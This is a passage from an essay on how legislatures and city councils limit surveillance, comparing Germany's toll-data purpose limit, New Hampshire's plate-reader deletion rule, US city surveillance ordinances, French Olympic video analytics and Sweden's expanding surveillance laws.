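Pandemic systems lasted about three years, so their limits did not have to survive for long. Germany has charged trucks to use its motorways since January 2005. Devices in the cabs record each truck's route by satellite, and cameras on gantries photograph vehicles to catch drivers who have not paid. The operator, Toll Collect, therefore holds records of where many trucks have been.

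The law confines these records to tolling. The Humanistische Union, a German civil liberties group, says in its statement *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer* that the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, had agreed to the system only on that condition.

Investigators asked for toll data before the system had charged any tolls. In August 2003 a court in Gummersbach allowed them to demand information about a stolen truck, because it did not think the toll law ruled out ordinary criminal procedure. Parliament responded in 2004 by amending the law to say that nobody may transfer, use or seize the data under any other law. In 2006 a court in Magdeburg refused a similar request. The amendment closed the kind of gap that Singapore's minister had overlooked, where one provision limits what data may be used for, another gives the police a general power to obtain data, and neither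 refers to the other.

Two interior ministers have since tried to lift the purpose limit on toll data, but neither got a law through. Wolfgang Schäuble announced a draft in late 2005. In 2013 federal police caught a truck driver who had fired hundreds of shots at other vehicles over about five years. Because they could not use the toll data, they had set up their own plate readers along the motorways and compared the results with mobile phone records. The head of the federal police wanted access to toll data for such cases, and Hans-Peter Friedrich raised the idea again during coalition talks later that year.

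The case for access grew stronger in 2017, when police arrested a truck driver for murdering a jogger near Freiburg. Toll records from Austria, where he had killed another woman in 2014, helped them find him, but German law barred them from using German toll records. Politicians in the state of Baden-Württemberg called for an exception for serious crimes, again without success.

Parliament has readily amended the toll law for other reasons. It extended the toll to all federal trunk roads in 2018 and to smaller trucks in 2024, so the system now covers many more journeys. An amendment published in December 2025 deals with a new app that lets drivers register trips on their own phones. According to the Bundestag (2025), the bill gives the toll agency and the operator a legal basis for using the app's data in toll checks. It does not give police a basis for using the data in criminal cases.

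The rule has therefore survived more than twenty years of requests, including some prompted by murders. Because the records exist, a single vote could open them, but the vote would be public and opponents could point to the original bargain. A separate law has also relieved some of the pressure by letting German police, since 2021, use plate readers on public roads to look for wanted people. The toll rule thus limits the use of one set of records more than it limits surveillance of the motorways.

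### New Hampshire's three minutes

In New Hampshire, police may now use plate readers for many purposes but can keep almost none of the results. The state prohibited the devices almost entirely in 2007. NHPR (2014) reported that police in Hanover had scanned parked cars without legal authority, and that this partly prompted a bill to allow the readers. The state's police chiefs supported the bill, but the House rejected it 250 to 97, according to Government Technology's *New Hampshire Axes License Plate Reader Bill*.

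New Hampshire's legislature, the General Court, allowed number plate readers in 2016 under strict conditions. *Number Plate Scanning Device* (2016) requires a reader to be mounted on a vehicle and operated by an officer who is present, which rules out the roadside cameras that Flock sells to towns elsewhere. The main rule, in *Use of Number Plate Scanning Devices Regulated*, forbids police to record or transmit plate readings anywhere and requires the system to destroy them beyond recovery within three minutes.

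Two exceptions allow police to keep a reading until the end of a court case: if the alert led to an arrest, a citation or protective custody, or if it identified a vehicle in a missing-person or wanted broadcast. Police need more than a match to stop a car.

The list of permitted purposes limits police much less than the deletion rule does. It covers murders and stolen cars but also suspended licences, motor vehicle violations and "case-specific criminal investigative surveillance". Police may look for vehicles near a recent crime, but a reader holds only the last three minutes of plates, so the reader would have to be nearby almost as the crime happened. At the top speed of 1,500 plates a minute, it could hold no more than 4,500. If a cruiser read 5,000 plates a day and kept them for 30 days, formerly Flock's default, it would hold 150,000.

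This combination leaves a New Hampshire department with very little data that another agency could request or misuse. Towns elsewhere have to search Flock's audit logs for signs that outsiders misused their data.

Compliance is hard to confirm. Departments must register their readers and report each year on the number of devices, matches, stops and arrests, but none of these figures shows whether the software deleted plates on time. The attorney general may inspect the devices and, if an agency repeatedly breaks the law, can ask a court to ban it from using them, but the statute does not require regular inspections. The police chief in Lincoln, the first town with a working reader, told The Laconia Daily Sun that modifying the software to comply had taken until the year after the law came into force (*License Plate Reader*). The limit therefore also depends on the supplier, and another modification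 could lengthen the period.

For several years hardly anyone tested the rule. License plate readers cost between $12,000 and $16,000 each, and nearby chiefs told the newspaper that they would rather buy body cameras or had few stolen cars to find. The police chiefs' association had also pledged to lobby against any loosening for ten years. This restraint came mostly from the price and the pledge, though an observer in 2018 could easily have credited the statute.

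By 2024 the price had apparently fallen. The state's safety department estimated that expanding the readers could cost about $2,016 per cruiser, or some $504,000 for 250 cruisers. The estimate appears in the New Hampshire General Court's *Relative to the use of automated license plate readers* (2024), a Senate bill to let police keep readings for 180 days instead of three minutes. The bill would also have deleted the provision that a match alone is not enough suspicion for a stop. A committee voted 5 to 0 to send it for further study, and the Senate agreed. This is the best evidence that the rule has withstood pressure to change it, though a single bill that never reached a vote on its merits is a much milder test than the German toll law has faced.

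The legislature then had to act because the whole regulation was due to lapse on 1 January 2027. Committees in both chambers unanimously backed a bill to make it permanent, and the governor signed it on 28 May 2026, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *Relative to the use of number plate scanning devices* (2026). The Palm Bayer reported that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, has since suggested New Hampshire's ban on roadside readers as a model for his state.

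However, a rule about plate readers does not cover other equipment. In August, Matherly (2026) reported in *Monitor Investigates* that Flock listening devices had appeared on poles near the state prison in Concord. These devices do not scan plates, so the three-minute rule does not apply to what they record.

### Crimes that deleted records might have helped solve

On 12 December 2025, a Flock camera in Providence, Rhode Island, photographed a grey rental car. Claudio Neves Valente, who had rented the car, carried out a mass shooting at Brown University the next day. A city spokeswoman called the picture "instrumental" in the investigation, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Data privacy concerns spark debate on the future of Flock cameras* (2026). New Hampshire's rule would have required police to delete the record on 12 December, before they had any reason to look for it.

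Fortune (2025) gives the technology less credit. Neves Valente had covered his face as he walked away from the campus and had switched the plates on his rental cars, so cameras were of little use at first. The breakthrough was a local man's Reddit post, which led police to the car. Five days after the shooting, they found Neves Valente dead in Salem, New Hampshire, but by then he had killed a professor in Massachusetts. The plate records helped end the search, but police used them too late to prevent the second attack.

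Under New Hampshire's rule, the investigators could still have put the plate on an alert list once they knew it, and any cruiser with a reader could have spotted the car from then on. But they could not have looked up where the car had been during the previous month, which a national network of stored records allows.

Nobody knows how often a crime goes unsolved because police cannot run such a search. In Germany, investigators can name the toll records they needed and ask parliament to open them, because the records exist. When a system deletes its records within minutes, police can rarely show what was in them, so it is hard to measure how much the rule hinders investigations or to justify relaxing it.

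## Council votes, public reports and expiry dates

New Hampshire's legislature set one rule on plate readers for every police force in the state. By January 2022, 22 American cities and counties instead had ordinances requiring their own elected councils to vote on each surveillance tool, according to *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022), a fact sheet written to promote such ordinances. These ordinances allow any use that a majority will approve in public, so how much they limit surveillance depends on how often councils refuse.

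### The parts of an ordinance

NACDL's *Garbage In, Gospel Out* lists the usual parts: an impact report, a use policy, a council vote, annual reports and some means of enforcement. The version in San Diego City Council's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024) works as follows:

1. City staff write an impact report on what the tool does, what it costs, whom it might harm, what happened in other cities and what else could do the job.
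2. They draft a use policy that names the permitted uses, who may see the data and how long the city keeps it.
3. They hold a public meeting in every district where they would use the tool. A volunteer Privacy Advisory Board then has 90 days to advise.
4. The council may approve the tool only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the use will safeguard civil rights, and that no effective alternative would cost less and intrude less.
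5. Each February staff report on how they used the tool, and the council can keep, change or end the approval.

Staff also need a new vote before they use a tool "for a purpose, in a manner, or in a location" that the policy does not describe. The annual report must list software updates that expanded what the tool can do. *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026), from the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, tells departments to ask their vendors about such updates.

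Enforcement is weaker. If the city watches a resident in breach of the ordinance, the resident can sue for at least $1,000, but the city first has 30 days to fix the problem, and fixing it is a defence. The court can award at most $15,000 in legal fees, which would cover little of the cost of a contested case. City staff assigned to federal task forces are exempt for that work.

### San Diego's streetlights

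San Diego wrote its ordinance after a clear case of function creep. In 2016 the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors to monitor traffic and parking. PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a reposted history from the San Diego Union-Tribune, reports that the Sustainability Department proposed the project and that the police took well over a year to realize that about 3,000 of the lights contained cameras. In 2018 detectives began using the video, at first for serious cases such as a fatal shooting at a restaurant. Footage also helped convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man.

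The police wrote their own rules for access, and neither the public nor the council knew for months, according to Vice's *Streetlight spy cameras have led to a massive privacy backlash*. Goodman and Paul (2020), in *San Diego, Street Smarts and Surveillance*, call the project "intrusive data-gathering in plain sight" and argue against the idea that anyone tricked the city. The council had bought the cameras openly, but it had not approved police use of them. The mayor ordered the network turned off in 2020.

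San Diego's surveillance ordinance passed in August 2022 and gave departments a year to get their existing tools approved. Cities Today reported that when the year was nearly over, no tool had completed the process and the city might have had to pause some that it used daily. The council moved the deadline to September 2026. In early 2024 it exempted police databases, fixed security cameras on city property and software that police use to analyse data from approved tools. Some correction was sensible, because the original definition covered more than 300 technologies, including Google Maps and newsletter software, and Mayor Todd Gloria's office had fairly complained about it. But the amendments also rolled back a safeguard. One exempt database, according to KPBS's *San Diego exempts police databases, security cameras from surveillance transparency law* (2024), was a regional police network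 that the federal border agency could also search.

In August 2023 San Diego's council approved 500 new streetlight cameras with plate readers. In November 2025 the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board (2026) recommended that the city stop using the plate readers until the police had made changes, and said that both the police and the vendor, Flock, were breaking the ordinance. A council committee voted unanimously to disregard the advice, 10News reported. On the evening of 9 December the full council approved policies for 54 police tools, including the plate readers by 5 votes to 3, according to Times of San Diego's *City Council backs SDPD surveillance policies despite opposition* (2025). In mid-2026 a majority of the council voted to continue the Flock contract.

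Then, on 12 November 2026, news broke that police had allegedly used the readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. Four days later, the council, which had brought its annual review forward from December, voted 7 to 0 to end the programme. PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a reposted KPBS report, quotes Gloria on why he didn't use his veto: "safeguards alone are not enough". Officers lost access by noon the day after the vote.

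The council used the annual review to stop a tool that the police wanted to keep, so the approval did eventually constrain the police. The council had not stopped the tool at the previous year's review, when the city's own advisers reported violations. Alleged misuse and fear that immigration agents would get the data both changed votes.

### Few refusals in Oakland and Seattle

Most councils approve what they are asked to approve. The 2022 fact sheet counted one permanently rejected proposal under California's seven ordinances and no orders to stop using existing equipment. The fact sheet presented this as good news, because it was meant to reassure another city that the model was practical. It argued that the model works through the amendments that advisers and residents obtain before the vote. This is plausible, but a count of amendments would not show whether they removed anything the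 police wanted.

Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission was long the model for others, and the city's chief privacy officer said that the council had unanimously approved each of its recommendations. That record did little to test the commission, because the two bodies agreed. In 2025 they disagreed over a $2.25 million plan to expand the police camera network. The commission voted 4 to 2 against the plan, according to Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025), and a council committee then failed to pass it. Two commissioners resigned, blaming the city's growing emphasis on mass surveillance, Local News Matters reported. The full council approved the expansion anyway in December, according to Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025).

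The commission still reviews the tools each year, though sometimes late. Its papers for November 2025 included a police report on 2024 (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, 2025). In June 2026 it unanimously backed sharing license plate data with the public works department and the city attorney, and asked the police to report on whether the sharing had been effective (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, 2026). This extension was authorized, but the commission did not say what findings would change its mind.

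Seattle passed its ordinance in 2017 and spent about five years reviewing more than two dozen older tools. The council does not appear to have refused any of them outright. In 2024 the mayor dropped a plan for gunshot detectors, citing the budget, so the council never had to decide on it. That October the council approved police cameras in several neighbourhoods and a centre to monitor them, and in 2025 it voted to add more areas, despite objections from the city's surveillance advisers.

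### New York publishes but does not vote

New York's POST Act of 2020 requires the police to publish an impact and use policy for each surveillance technology and to invite comments. It gives the council no vote. The city charter does not let the council deny the police a surveillance tool, according to Restore the Fourth's *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances*. *New CCOPS on the Beat* (DeGroff and Cahn, 2021) rated New York's law the weakest of the early ordinances it assessed, according to a summary in Hogan Lovells' *Surveillance report*.

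The law requires the police department's inspector general to check compliance. In 2022 the inspector general found that the department had grouped different tools under broad policies, which let it add new tools without telling anybody, and that much of the text was too general to be informative. The department rejected most of the recommendations. The 2024 review of drones found units flying them outside the published rules, which showed that the problem continued.

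Disclosure still helped, because without a published policy the inspector general would have had nothing to compare the flights with. In 2025 the council amended the law to require a separate policy for each technology. This closes the gap found in 2022 but still leaves the decision with the police.

### Berkeley, from a moratorium to a drone fleet

In 2015 Berkeley's council banned its police from buying or using drones for one year. *Eyes in the Sky* (Grimes, 2023) points out that the police had no plans to use one, so the ban stopped nothing. By 2023 the police were drafting a policy for drones borrowed from neighbouring forces. Its list of permitted uses began with disasters and missing people but also included "sideshows", where drivers perform stunts in the street, and any situation that would otherwise put officers at risk. The city's Police Accountability Board warned of serious harm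 to privacy.

An ordinance that required a vote only before a city bought a drone would not cover a borrowed one. Borrowing also lets a police force gain experience with the equipment, and build a case for owning it, at little cost.

By early 2026 the Berkeley police wanted their own first-responder drones, with a policy that listed 13 emergency uses. Maftah, whose review for the board found little evidence that San Francisco's drones solved crimes, recommended that the council reject the plan. As a fallback, she proposed a twelve-month pilot for violent crime, fires and searches. The pilot would end automatically, and the council would set its measures of success by ordinance before the first flight.

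On 24 March the council discussed the wider surveillance package that included the drones and took no action. It had planned to return to the matter in June, but scheduled a vote for 7 May because its plate reader contract with Flock was due to expire in July, according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026). Expiry dates are meant to put pressure on those who want to keep a tool, but this one also pushed the council to decide quickly.

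### San Francisco's week of lethal robots

A 2021 California law requires local elected bodies to approve policies for military-style police equipment, including drones and ground robots. CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026) reports that the law is one reason routine drone hearings became fierce arguments in 2026.

San Francisco's police had about a dozen working robots, which they used mainly to inspect suspected bombs. When the department submitted its policy in 2022, a city supervisor, Aaron Peskin, added a sentence forbidding the use of robots as force against any person. The police replaced it with one that allowed robots to kill when lives were in imminent danger and no other option was better. They cited a 2016 case in which Dallas police used a robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had murdered five officers.

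On 29 November 2022 the Board of Supervisors approved the policy by 8 votes to 3. City ordinances need a second vote, which is usually a formality. Between the two votes, the decision made news around the world and residents protested at City Hall. On 6 December the board reversed itself, banned lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

This is one of the clearest tests of a limit in local government, because the police asked for the power and the board had already approved it. Without the state law, the police might have armed a robot with explosives in an emergency and explained afterwards, as the Dallas police did. The wait before the second vote gave the public a week to react to a decision most people had not known was coming.

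In March 2024, the city's voters loosened its general surveillance ordinance by passing Proposition E. The measure lets the police use a new surveillance technology for a year before submitting a policy for approval. The voters had the authority to make this change, but it means that the supervisors will now often vote on a tool that officers already rely on.

### France's Olympic cameras

France attached an end date to its trial of automated video analysis. A law of May 2023, written for the Paris Olympics, let the authorities run software on live camera pictures at large sporting, cultural and recreational events until 31 March 2025. A decree limited the software to eight kinds of event:

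- an abandoned object
- a weapon
- a fire
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a person or vehicle going the wrong way
- a person or vehicle entering a closed area
- a crowd that is too dense
- a sudden crowd movement

The law banned facial recognition and other biometric identification, and the software could only alert a person. This made the approved scope unusually precise, but it was still wider than the Games that justified it. It covered concerts and lasted almost seven months after the Paralympics.

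The law also required an evaluation, which an independent committee delivered in January 2025. The software did well at detecting people in closed areas, but its results on crowds varied with the place and the camera angle. It was poor at recognizing falls and abandoned objects. In the national railway's stations, 62 per cent of 270 alerts for abandoned objects were false, and staff found only 21 useful.

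Officials backed an extension before these results were available. In September 2024 Laurent Nuñez, then the Paris police chief, told members of parliament that he favoured one, and the government soon said it wanted to keep the technology. In early 2025 parliament amended a transport security bill to extend the trial to the end of 2027. In April, after the trial had lapsed, the Constitutional Council struck out the amendment because it had too little connection with the original bill.

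So the end date held only because of a rule about amendments, and the judges did not consider whether the software worked. In June 2025 the Senate voted to revive the trial until the end of 2027, this time in a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps, and the National Assembly debated that bill in early 2026. Because of the expiry date, parliament was deciding whether to restart the software rather than whether to stop it, but this did not give more weight to the poor results for abandoned objects.

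### Sweden's precedents

Sweden's surveillance laws are an example of a legislature voting on each step, over a much longer period. Naarttijärvi's *Verfassungsblog* essay traces them from 1973, when parliament allowed the security service to tap the phones of suspected foreign terrorists whom Sweden wanted to deport but could not. In a typical year the power applied to no more than three people. Legislators said plainly that it departed from normal legal protections and was acceptable only because it was so narrow.

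After an assassin killed the prime minister, Olof Palme, in 1986, a committee considered extending the power to Swedish citizens and concluded that further exceptions were "out of the question". Sweden relaxed the limit only after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the later bombings in Madrid and London.

| Year | Change | Argument for it |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | The security service may use secret surveillance to prevent terrorism and certain other crimes, whoever the suspect is | The 1973 law showed that this was nothing new |
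| 2012 | Agencies may obtain past phone records, including locations, on their own authority | Courts would be slow, and strict rules would hinder intelligence work |
| 2013 | Police and the security service may direct the military's interception of cable traffic, but may not receive reports on matters under criminal investigation | The ban would keep intelligence separate from policing |
| 2015 | A "significant risk" of serious crime replaces specific reasons to expect one, with a lower threshold for members of dangerous groups | Evidence of a future crime was too hard to find |
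| 2019 | Reports may continue during a criminal investigation, but police may not use them as part of it | The ban would cut off warnings just as a plot became clear |

In 2007 the government cited a law as a precedent, although its authors had insisted that it must not become one. The changes of 2015 and 2019 were safeguard rollbacks, and both times the government argued that a condition was impractical. The 2019 argument is hard to fault on its own terms, since nobody would want intelligence about a bomb plot to stop when detectives open a file. But a limit only has an effect when it gets in the way, so being impractical is not a sufficient reason to remove it.

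Sweden also tightened its rules in 2019, when it transferred decisions on phone records from the police to prosecutors after a ruling by the European Union's top court. The expiry date on the 2007 law had less effect. Parliament extended the law, then made it permanent from 2015, along with the lower threshold.

### Renewing on evidence, and the cost of asking

Legislators base a renewal on evidence if some evaluation result would have led them to end the programme. To do this, they have to state that result in advance, assign the evaluation to someone who does not run the tool, and read it before they vote. In a routine renewal, they consider only whether the tool has been useful, and its users can nearly always find a case in which it was.

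French law could have allowed each type of detection to continue only if fewer than a third of its alerts were false. Parliament would then have dropped the detection of abandoned objects, where 62 per cent of alerts were false, and could have kept the alerts for closed areas if they met the standard. It would not have had to accept or reject the whole system. The threshold would be a political choice, since a false alert about a bag wastes a guard's time while a missed bomb can kill people, but members would have made that choice before they knew which side it favoured.

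Repeated votes can cause long delays. San Diego's ordinance requires staff to submit at least one older tool a month for review. At that minimum pace, reviewing the original list of 300 would have taken 25 years. Delays can keep a useful tool from a short-staffed police force, and an expiry date can end a good programme because a parliament is deadlocked or a bill is badly drafted. Advocates reply that the burden is small. Their fact sheet reports no evidence of higher staffing costs in seven Californian jurisdictions, six of which averaged about ten policies each, and quotes an Oakland transport manager who said the process had improved his department's work. San Diego's experience suggests that the burden depends heavily on how broadly a city defines surveillance.

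Crowded agendas also weaken the votes, because a council that approves 54 policies in an evening cannot have examined most of them closely. San Diego's ordinance partly addresses this by requiring the advisory board to rank older tools by their likely effect on civil rights and review those with the most serious effects first. A city could go further and let low-risk tools continue unless a council member objects, which would leave time to debate plate readers and drones.
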